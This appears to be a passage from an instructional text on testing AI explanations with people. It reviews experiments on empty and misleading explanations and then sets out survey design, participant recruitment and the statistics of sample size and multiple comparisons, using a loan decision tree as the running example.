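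Researchers have since tried empty explanations on users of AI, with mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several of these experiments. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues ran a small study of a prototype app that recommended healthy food, and found that empty explanations raised people's trust in the app as much as real ones did. Liu found that empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier more often when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none.

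### Chess moves and pension ages

Most of those experiments recorded opinions. Shymanski, Brue and Sen also tested what people had learned, first with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles about two tactics, the fork and the pin, while an AI assistant recommended moves. One group received no explanations, another received empty ones that only restated the recommendation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. Participants then solved up to five puzzles without help and rated nine statements on a seven-point scale.

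The score for a puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so someone who solved a puzzle with the minimum of two moves in 30 seconds scored 1/√60, or 0.129. That was the average test score of the group with informative explanations. The group with empty ones averaged 0.102, which corresponds to two moves in 48 seconds. The difference was statistically significant, but the gap between informative explanations and none was not. The researchers had discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants gave up, took too long or made too many mistakes. This probably did not favour any group, since each kept about 56 percent of its attempts.

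Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Shymanski and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that people would find empty and informative explanations equally satisfying. With only about 30 respondents per group and no equivalence test, the data cannot establish that the two are equally satisfying. The experiment also failed to support the paper's main premise, that almost any explanation satisfies people more than none. If anything, the group without explanations was slightly more satisfied, possibly because the other groups' screens blurred and they had to wait whenever an explanation appeared.

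*Beyond Satisfaction* describes a larger and better experiment. The researchers recruited 189 people in the United States and divided them into three groups of 63. Participants read the age, lifespan, marital status and basic pension entitlement of imaginary people. They then chose the age at which each person should start drawing a state pension to receive the most money over a lifetime. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best answer. Two groups also saw an AI agent's explanation, which the researchers had written. For someone who should wait until 70, the empty version was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." In the informative version, the agent said that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Participants then completed ten test scenarios without explanations.

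| | No explanation | Empty | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: average test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pensions: average test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who read empty ones. An equivalence test with a margin of half a year showed that empty explanations led to practically the same errors as no explanations. So the empty explanations were indeed uninformative, and a good measure should have distinguished them from the informative ones.

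The two groups' ratings of satisfaction with the agent were equivalent within half a point on the seven-point scale. This is less surprising given that two of the three statements they rated were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and people can enjoy a friendly assistant without learning anything from it.

Participants also rated another three statements about whether the explanations had helped, for example by giving "helpful insight to solve future scenarios". The informative explanations scored 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the data could neither confirm nor rule out a difference. These ratings had a correlation of −0.32 with test errors, so people who found the explanations helpful tended to make fewer errors, whereas satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with errors (−0.07). Asking people what they learned therefore seems to be a better, though still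 weak, guide to the quality of an explanation than asking what they enjoyed. However, participants filled in the survey after the test, so part of the −0.32 correlation may come from people who did well and gave the explanations the credit.

Neither experiment used a decision tree, but it is easy to write an empty explanation of a tree's decision to use as a control. A lender could tell a rejected applicant, "Our decision tree checked your details, and they led to a leaf that predicts 'reject'." That is true of everyone the lender rejects. If applicants rate this sentence as highly as the actual path their details took through the tree, their ratings do not depend on the path's content.

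### Rules that hid race and gender

Readers can notice when an explanation is empty, but not when it is false and looks reasonable. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this with models that predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

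The researchers then built a model the students ought to reject. It used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. A program wrote three sets of if-then rules to imitate the model, with different restrictions on the features each set could include. In the next stage, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one set of rules and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

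| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four features | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted features | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students all judged the same model. Their trust depended on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender, and their written reasons confirmed this. Trust did not depend on fidelity, since the rules with the highest fidelity produced almost no trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

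Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The paper reports that the most misleading rules made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but that figure would have roughly halved if one more student had trusted the model itself. Still, the difference between about one in ten and nearly nine in ten is far too large to attribute to chance. More recently, *When AI Persuades* (2026) also found that people trusted deliberately misleading explanations almost as much as honest ones.

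These rules could match the model so closely because its features were correlated, which is the reason Rudin gave. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the extreme case, in which two features always have the same value. If a model uses one and its explanation uses the other, their predictions always match, so the explanation has perfect fidelity even though it names the wrong feature.

A surrogate tree can come close to this. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans in a town with a river. A neural network rejects the 300 who live north of the river and accepts the 700 who live south of it. Of the northerners, 294 rent their homes, while only 8 of the southerners do. A surrogate tree with the single question "Do you own a home?" would reject the renters and accept the owners. It would agree with the network on 294 rejections and 692 acceptances, so its fidelity would be 98.6 percent. Calculating fidelity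 separately for each output would expose a surrogate that accepts everyone, but not this tree, which matches 98 percent of the rejections and 98.9 percent of the acceptances.

An auditor could expose this tree by moving every applicant to the other side of the river, leaving all their other details unchanged, and running both models again. The network would reverse all 1,000 decisions and the tree would reverse none. Their decisions would then match only for the 14 applicants on whom they had differed before, and fidelity would fall from 98.6 to 1.4 percent. But this test requires access to the network, and a rejected applicant has only the tree's explanation.

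A lender could produce such a tree by withholding addresses from the program that builds it, whether to mislead readers or to protect applicants' privacy. Readers can discover the problem only with information from outside the explanation. In a follow-up, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the model, including explanations of how it treated people of different races, and only one student trusted the model.

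A tree that makes the decisions itself has faithful paths, but it can still discriminate. If the lender replaced the network with the one-question tree, the lender would reject 98 percent of northerners, even though the tree's question is not about where they live.

### What readers add to an explanation

Even a faithful explanation leaves things out, and readers may guess at what is missing. For example, the applicant at leaf E of the lender's tree reads that her income is high, she does not own a home, she has missed a payment, and the lender has rejected her.

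| What she might conclude | Can she tell from her path? | According to the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone else with the same three answers gets the same result | yes | true |
| She would have succeeded if she owned a home | no | true |
| A missed payment always leads to rejection | no | false (leaf C) |
| Income matters most, because the lender checked it first | no | false (missed payments make a difference for more of the possible applicants) |

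Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how often people draw such unsupported conclusions. Their 200 participants, mostly without technical training, read explanations of models that predict the risk of disease. The model was a decision tree for 99 participants and a logistic regression for the other 101. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, and a sentence about what would have changed the result. For each explanation, they marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the two could be shown to be true or false from the explanation.

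People did much better on statements that the explanation settled than on those it left open. With the map, 85 percent judged the settled statements correctly, compared with 68 percent for the importance chart, 53 percent for the sentence about a different result and 50 percent for the model itself. For statements left open, the best result was 39 percent, for the sentence about a different result. People understood the map and the importance chart best and found them easiest, but also read too much into them most often. A high comprehension score therefore does not show that readers know what an explanation leaves open.

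Readers of the decision tree's explanations recognised these limits significantly less often than readers of the logistic regression's. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are prone to misread models that seem easy to understand, and observe that people tend to take the feature at the top of a tree as the most important. However, the gap may partly reflect differences in the statements people judged. Those who saw the tree itself judged whether blood pressure had the most impact on a prediction, while those who saw the regression judged what would happen if blood pressure and weight increased.

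Some errors may also come from habits people bring to quizzes. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average, perhaps because it felt like giving up. This does not seem to explain all the errors, because among people who saw the model itself or the importance chart, those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to these statements were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

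Psychologists use the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for the feeling that one understands something in more depth than one does. People may be sure they know how a zip works until someone asks them to describe it. Chromik and colleagues found the illusion in readers of AI explanations in 2021. According to *Beyond Satisfaction*, people who had seen explanations of individual predictions overestimated how well they understood the system, especially if they did not know the subject. They lowered their ratings after a test of their understanding. The illusion could also explain why people in the heart-disease study who had read only one patient's path said they understood how the tree would treat another patient. Ratings that people give before they try to use an explanation are therefore likely to be too high.

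### Correcting a misreading

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found that giving people the information an explanation lacks is often not enough to stop them from misreading it. They interviewed nine people about explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature changed. The curves do not show how much each feature contributed to the current score, yet all nine participants used them to rank the features, for instance by picking the steepest curve. When the researchers added an explanation that did contain the ranking, some participants used it to confirm what they had already concluded, and others ignored it.

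The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells users why the explanation they see cannot answer their question, then shows them one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who saw either the curves or a chart of how much each feature contributed to one applicant's score. A third had no chatbot, a third had a version that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third had the full version. Those with a chatbot asked it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

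| Recognised that they could not tell | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the full chatbot, people also did better on the four questions that the explanation did answer, by about 13 percentage points for both explanations. If they had only learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on those questions. The groups with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without one, so some of their advantage may come from the extra practice. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because those groups took about the same time. It suggests that people learn the limits of an explanation better when they also see where to find the missing answer. Nobody tested whether the lesson lasted beyond the session.

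People who had learned from a chatbot only about the limits of the contribution chart understood the chart better than people who had used no chatbot, but unexpectedly rated it as less detailed. A researcher who relied on ratings would have concluded that this chatbot had made the explanation worse.

A lender could use the same approach with a path. It could tell the applicant at leaf E that her path does not show which changes would have led to a loan, then add that it accepts applicants with her income who own a home. The experiment did not include trees, so the benefit would need testing. A path may be easier to supplement than the neural network's explanations, because the rest of the tree contains all the missing answers.

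### Satisfaction as an aim in itself

One possible objection to some of these experiments is that satisfaction does not have to measure anything else. A lender may only want applicants to feel that it treated them courteously, and a questionnaire measures that directly. In the chess paper, Shymanski and colleagues themselves describe situations where an empty explanation is suitable. A patient may want to hear that a recommended drug treats their illness without learning the drug's chemistry. Someone whose self-driving car takes the same detour every day may need no explanation.

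The reply is right if the aim is only to satisfy people. Two explanations that satisfy them equally have then succeeded equally, and the test errors in the pension experiment are irrelevant. But satisfaction is not evidence of anything else. A lender who reports that applicants were satisfied with their paths has not shown that the applicants could find a mistake in their application or work out what to change.

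In both experiments by Shymanski and colleagues, people who received empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with their practice than people who received no explanation. The reply therefore also does not show that empty explanations are a good way to satisfy people.

The case for counting satisfaction as a success is weakest when the explanation is false. The law students who approved of the bail model did so because they believed the rules described it, and students who saw the model itself overwhelmingly rejected it. Such satisfaction would probably disappear if people learned that the explanation was false, so a lender who counts it as a success is relying on applicants not finding out.

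## How to design a survey and where surveys go wrong

The lender could use either its original tree, which checks income first, or the rearranged one, which checks missed payments first. Both produce the same decisions, but nobody has tested which one people understand better. A survey could settle this if the researcher prevents several common mistakes before collecting answers.

### One claim and four groups

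The claim that the rearranged tree is easier to understand is too vague to test. A survey could instead test whether people who see the rearranged tree can more often tell if a change in an applicant's circumstances would change the lender's decision. In *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019) put the choice of what to measure first, and repeat Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice that the claim should match the type of evaluation. A quiz about changes in circumstances cannot show that applicants will think the lender is fair, or that loan officers will catch the tree's bad predictions.

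To test whether loan officers catch bad predictions, the researcher would need cases the officers could not judge without help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* points out that people who can solve a problem themselves do not need the explanation. Their decisions therefore reveal little about it.

The claim requires a comparison between two groups, one for each tree. Two more groups make the results easier to interpret.

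| Group | What participants see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the lender's tree | main comparison |
| Rearranged | the tree that starts with missed payments | main comparison |
| No tree | only the names of the three things the lender checks | shows how far common sense gets people |
| Swapped | the original tree with the predictions at leaves A and B exchanged | shows whether people answer from the tree in front of them |

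Shymanski and colleagues argue that a group given no explanation is a weak comparison by itself. Suh and colleagues found even weaker comparisons in some papers, which asked people to choose between the researchers' explanation and one with grammatical errors or flawed logic.

The two main groups should also receive the same information. The lender's two trees meet this requirement because they describe the same policy. If the researcher printed the number of past borrowers at each leaf of only one tree, or compared a whole tree with a single path, a difference in scores could come from the extra information rather than the arrangement.

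### Questions that common sense cannot answer

In each question, respondents read a description of an applicant and say whether the decision would change if one fact were different. For example, an applicant has a low income, no home and a missed payment. Would the lender accept her if she owned a home? The answer is no. There are eight possible applicants and three facts to change, which makes 24 questions.

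Asking all 24 questions would be a mistake, because participants could get more than half right without using the tree. The decision changes in only ten of them, so a participant who always answered "no" would score 14 out of 24, or 58 percent. A participant who ignored the tree and assumed that missed payments decide everything would score 18, or 75 percent.

The researcher can keep both strategies from working by asking ten questions, two about missed payments, four about income and four about owning a home, with "yes" as the correct answer to half the questions on each subject. Someone who always answers "no" then gets five right, as does someone who considers only missed payments. The scores of the group with no tree will show whether some other everyday assumption still helps people answer correctly.

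If the questions are balanced this way, the researcher can keep the lender's features instead of replacing them with meaningless letters, as Friedler and colleagues did. Keeping the real features matters if the results are to apply to real applicants.

The swapped tree is a further check on whether participants use the diagrams. It gives the opposite answer to the original on all four income questions, so participants who read it carefully will get them all wrong by the original's answer key, while those who ignore it will probably get some right. If the swapped group's answers resemble those of the group with no tree, people are not using the diagrams, and comparing the two main groups means little. The researcher should tell the swapped group afterwards that their tree was wrong.

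The questions must also be hard enough to reveal a difference between the trees. If the survey only asked people to classify applicants, nearly everyone might succeed with both trees, as they did with the animals.

### Who takes part

The claim is about people who apply for loans, so the participants should resemble them. Bibal and colleagues make this a rule, but they also defend using students in some cases. Students who have taken the same courses differ less from one another, so a real difference between two trees is easier to see, but the result may hold only for people like them. Piltaver and colleagues found that their experts did much better than their students on the harder tasks, and they warn that surveys of students alone could be biased.

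For a survey about rejected applicants, paid online workers are probably a better match than computing students, especially if the researcher selects people who have recently applied for credit. Online workers are still more used to forms and diagrams than many applicants are. To support a claim about loan officers, the researcher would need to survey loan officers, even if that meant a much smaller survey.

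Payment affects how hard people try. In a pilot for their chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus for each test puzzle that a participant solved without an error. They found that people had little reason to be careful after a first mistake, so they instead deducted a fifth of a puzzle's bonus for each mistake. Piltaver and colleagues offered no money, but after each task they showed respondents how they compared with the best, average and worst performers. With either method, people are likely to try harder than they would when reading a rejection letter, so the scores will show what people can do with a tree when they make an effort.

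### When a chatbot takes the survey

Online workers may also ask a language model for the answers. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with 712,930 submissions the same people had made on Prolific, a platform for research participants. Although 68 percent of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it in only 1 percent of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64 percent of those submissions.

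Most of the workers also used other chatbots, and the researchers could not see that use, so the true share may be higher. But people who use ChatGPT every week may get more help from it than the average worker.

The choice of platform seems to matter a great deal. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8 percent of the Prolific participants and 83.7 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model, based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions. The Prolific figure is higher than the 1 percent figure partly because this survey asked for written answers, while the 1 percent covers every kind of task. Shymanski and colleagues recruited their chess players on Mechanical Turk, which is another reason to treat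 that experiment with caution.

Although the lender's quiz has only yes-or-no questions, a participant could give a chatbot a picture of the tree and copy its answers. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers. If the chatbot is always right, it raises both groups' scores and shrinks the difference between them. For groups that would score 80 and 70 percent unaided, the 10-point gap would shrink to 9.9 points if 1 percent of each group used the chatbot, and to 1.6 points if 84 percent did.

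Researchers know about the problem but have no reliable remedy. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 44 of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers online had noticed some from language models. Nine of the 155 people who completed the whole survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it. Warnings and attention checks were the most common precautions. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of the responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and at least 27 percent of participants may still have used a language model.

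Removing everyone who looks suspicious does not help either. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three screening methods on 11,114 respondents to an online poll. Screening generally improved the data, but no method solved the problem, and matching people to a voter register increased error because it removed genuine respondents. The lender's researcher would do best to choose a platform with a good record, ask people not to use AI, and report the results with and without suspicious participants.

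### Practice, order and layout

People get better at reading trees as a survey goes on. Piltaver and colleagues noticed this in an early version of their survey, so they added an explained example before each task and a practice question that people had to answer correctly. They also kept the wording and layout of the questions the same throughout each task, so that people had less to get used to.

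In the lender's survey, everyone should practise on an unrelated tree before the researcher assigns them to a group. If people instead had to pass a practice question about their own group's tree, more of them would fail on the more confusing tree and be excluded. Those left in that group would be better at reading trees, so the two trees might seem equally clear.

Each participant should see only one of the lender's trees, because someone who has worked out the policy from the original tree already knows the answers for the rearranged one. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) also used separate groups, to keep one set of explanations from influencing ratings of another. Piltaver and colleagues instead had each respondent answer questions about many trees, which let them compare the same person's answers across trees and use far fewer respondents. This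 works when knowing one tree does not reveal the answers to the next.

The order of the ten questions matters too, because people may do better on the later ones through practice or worse through boredom. A *Latin square* spreads these effects evenly by rotating the order across participants. With four questions, it looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
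| Participant 2 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q1 |
| Participant 3 | Q3 | Q4 | Q1 | Q2 |
| Participant 4 | Q4 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |

Every question appears once in each position, so none has the advantage of always coming late. But Q2 comes straight after Q1 for three of the four participants, which is a problem if Q1 contains a hint for Q2. The orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 avoid this, because each question comes straight after every other question exactly once. Ten questions need ten orders, so the number of people in each group should be a multiple of ten.

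Piltaver and colleagues rotated questions only within a task and always presented the tasks from easiest to hardest. This helped beginners, but it makes the tasks harder to compare. People had more practice by the time they reached the last tasks, and they may also have had less patience, since the whole survey took nearly an hour on average.

Both trees should have the same colours, fonts and spacing, since drawing style strongly affected respondents' preferences in the animal survey. Piltaver and colleagues suggest placing shorter branches on the left, where people usually start reading. The researcher should apply this rule to both trees or neither.

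### Leading questions and questions with two meanings

After the quiz, the researcher might ask people what they thought of the tree. Piltaver and colleagues also asked for opinions last, so that beginners would have some experience to base them on. "How much did the diagram help you?" is a leading question because it assumes that the diagram helped. "How easy or difficult was the diagram to use?" allows either answer.

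Participants also try to work out what the researcher hopes to find, and many want to help. Psychologists call the clues they pick up *demand characteristics*. If the instructions mention "our improved tree", participants who want to help will rate it highly. Both groups should therefore get the same instructions, which should not mention a second tree.

Some people agree with almost any statement or choose the first acceptable answer. Mercer used both habits to measure the quality of poll data. The lender's researcher can ask people to rate "The diagram was easy to use" and, later, "The diagram was confusing". Anyone who strongly agrees with both probably did not read them. The researcher can also reverse the order of the answers for half the participants to see whether position affects their choices.

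Ambiguous questions are harder to spot because the answers can look normal. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey that asked how much people trust scientists to provide accurate information. A scientist who answers is rating their own group, while someone who thinks science has become political is answering a question about politics. Both may choose the same point on the scale. Similarly, "I would trust this tree" could mean that the tree predicts repayment well, that it treats applicants fairly, or that the lender will follow it.

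Researchers usually find such problems with a pilot, in which a few people talk through their answers. Bibal and colleagues cite research by Nielsen and Landauer in which five users found 85 percent of the usability problems in a design. If each user has a 31 percent chance of running into a given problem, the chance that at least one of five will do so is roughly the same, at 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. Five people can therefore reveal that a question is confusing, but they are too few to show which of two trees produces more correct answers.

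### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models can also answer a draft survey in the role of different people. Hazra and colleagues built a tool that gives a draft to 50 simulated participants and looks for disagreement in how they interpret the questions. This works even if the simulated participants are unrealistic, because a question that people could read in several incompatible ways is a bad question regardless of who notices the problem. Twelve researchers tried the tool on their own studies and found it useful.

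Using a model's answers as data is much riskier. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published experiments on explanations so that 14 language models could take part. The tasks included learning from explanations, deciding when to rely on an AI's advice, and rating plans that would turn a rejected loan application into an accepted one. The researchers compared how people and models ranked the explanations, except in the loan experiment, where they compared how closely each group's willingness to follow a plan was linked to how much the plan demanded. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

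This is promising, but three of the five experiments compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a random order would match the human order one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. Agreement among many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models learned from similar text and may make similar mistakes.

Kenny and colleagues explain how a language model can rank explanations correctly while getting the scores wrong. Suppose people score 80 percent with the rearranged tree and 70 percent with the original, and the model scores 95 and 93. The model is 15 points too high for the rearranged tree and 23 points too high for the original. These errors differ by 8 points, less than the 10-point gap between the human scores, so the model still ranks the rearranged tree higher. If the model scored 95 and 96, the errors would differ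 by 11 points and it would rank the original higher.

A strong model would probably answer every question about the lender's small trees correctly, so its answers would not produce a ranking. Kenny and colleagues had this problem with a text task that the models did well without any help. They conclude that models can complement tests with people but not replace them.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as survey respondents and found them good enough to suggest the direction of an effect in a pilot, but not to replace a human sample or to calculate how many people a study needs. The best model did no better than a simple statistical model built without data from those people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also cites research in which models' answers changed with the order and labels of the answer options.

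### How many people to ask

The researcher now has to decide how small a difference the survey should be able to detect. A gap between 80 and 70 percent correct would be large enough to matter to the lender. The researcher also has to set the *significance level* and the *power*, which by convention are usually 5 and 80 percent. The significance level is the chance of finding a significant difference when the trees are equally clear. The power is the chance of finding one when the gap exists.

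If each person answers one question, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The part in square brackets measures how much individual answers vary, and the bottom of the fraction is the square of the gap. For 80 and 70 percent,

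n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

so the two main groups need about 580 people between them. Smaller gaps are much more expensive to detect. For 80 against 75 percent, each group would need about 1,090.

A survey that is too small will often miss real differences and exaggerate the ones it detects. With 30 people in each group, the observed gap would have to reach about 22 points to be significant. If the true gap were 10 points, the survey would find a significant gap only about 15 percent of the time, and the published gap would then be more than double the true one.

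### Ten answers from one person

Asking one person ten questions is cheaper than asking ten people one question each, but the answers carry less information. Someone who misunderstands the diagram may get most of the questions wrong, so after the first few answers the rest are partly predictable. The *within-person correlation* measures how similar one person's answers are. At 0, they are no more alike than answers from different people, and at 1 they are identical.

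If each person gives m answers with a within-person correlation of r, the researcher divides the total number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)r

to find out how many independent answers they are worth. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, this number is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Sixty people give 600 answers, which are worth 600/2.8, or about 214. The researcher needs 290 in each group, so a survey with 60 people per group would be too small even though it appears to have twice as many answers as necessary.

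To get the equivalent of 290 independent answers, each group needs 290 × 2.8 = 812 answers, or 82 people. Rounding up to 90 lets the researcher give each of the ten question orders to the same number of people, and brings the total for all four groups to 360. The researcher should recruit a few more, since some will fail the attention checks. The recommender survey lost 18 of its 234 participants this way. Adding questions instead of people soon stops helping, because with a correlation of 0.2, one person's answers can never carry more information than five independent ones.

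The study of ChatGPT use on Prolific shows how large this effect can be. If its 712,930 submissions had been independent, the margin of error around the 1 percent figure would have been about 0.02 percentage points. But the submissions came from 408 workers, a few of whom used ChatGPT far more than the rest. Sehgal and colleagues accounted for this and got a margin of about 0.3 points, the same as they would have gotten from about 4,200 independent submissions.

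A survey can also have too few questions. If every participant answers the same ten, the survey tests those thoroughly but provides little evidence about any others. The lender's policy allows only 24 questions of this kind, so ten cover a good part of it. For a larger tree, the researcher should draw different questions for different participants.

### Many comparisons and a plan made in advance

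Four groups make six pairs, so comparing every pair on correct answers, time and ratings takes 18 tests. If there are no real differences between the groups, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 18 tests needs a p-value of at most 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. Xu and Malkin used the Šidák correction, which gives almost the same threshold. Piltaver and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With three tests and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the thresholds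 are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three results are significant, whereas only the first would be under the Bonferroni correction.

Correcting for three tests with Bonferroni's rule raises the number of independent answers needed per group from 290 to about 390. It is often better to choose one main comparison before the survey starts and present everything else as exploratory. Here, the main comparison is between correct answers with the original trees and with the rearranged ones.

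Readers can check that the researcher chose the main comparison first if there is a *preregistration*, a dated plan that the researcher files with a public registry before collecting data. For this survey, it would contain the main comparison, the ten questions, the number of participants, the statistical test and the exclusion rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered their apartment experiments.

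Exclusion rules need particular care because they can change the result. A researcher could exclude people who fail one attention check, or two, or who finish very quickly, or who seem to have used a chatbot. Someone who tries several rules and keeps the one with the clearest result will find differences that do not exist, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. Stopping the survey as soon as the result becomes significant has the same effect. Researchers may depart from the preregistered plan for a good reason, as long as the paper mentions the change. But preregistration does not improve a bad question or an unsuitable group of participants.

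### How published studies measure up

Fewer than 1 percent of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh and colleagues also examined the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts suggested that people had been involved, and found that 109 of them had not carried out a test with people. Some of these claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Many of the papers with a test used college students although the intended users were pilots, doctors or security experts, and some had only two or three experts. Many did not report the participants' expertise or whether the participants had any connection with the researchers.

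*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies with an average of 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 acknowledged their size as a limitation. A survey that splits 16 people into two groups of eight and asks each person one question can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 80 versus 20 percent correct. Studies that ask each person many questions can detect smaller differences.

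Most of the studies recruited people with medical training, partly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had already excluded 18 studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge and another 19 that left out important details. Few studies reported what their participants knew about AI, although this could affect how they read an explanation.

The choice of what to measure is more worrying. The review lists 29 studies that measured trust, but only two that measured reliance and one that measured whether the explanation correctly described the model's reasoning. Researchers often used questions with fixed answers, such as rating scales. The literature therefore provides very little evidence about whether clinicians should trust explanations, although it provides a good deal about whether they say they do.

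### A checklist for reading a published survey

- What exactly did participants do, and does the paper claim more than that task can show?
- What was the explanation compared with? Look for a group without an explanation, a serious alternative, and a deliberately faulty explanation.
- Did the groups get the same information in the same visual style?
- What score would someone get by guessing, or by using common sense without reading the explanation?
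- Who took part, how did the researchers find them, and could a chatbot have answered for them?
- How many people did the researchers exclude, from which groups, and did they set the rules beforehand?
- Did everyone see the explanations or questions in the same order?
- Would the rating questions let a dissatisfied person say so?
- How many people were there, as opposed to answers, and did the analysis allow for repeated answers from the same person?
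- How many comparisons did the researchers make, and which one did they name in advance?
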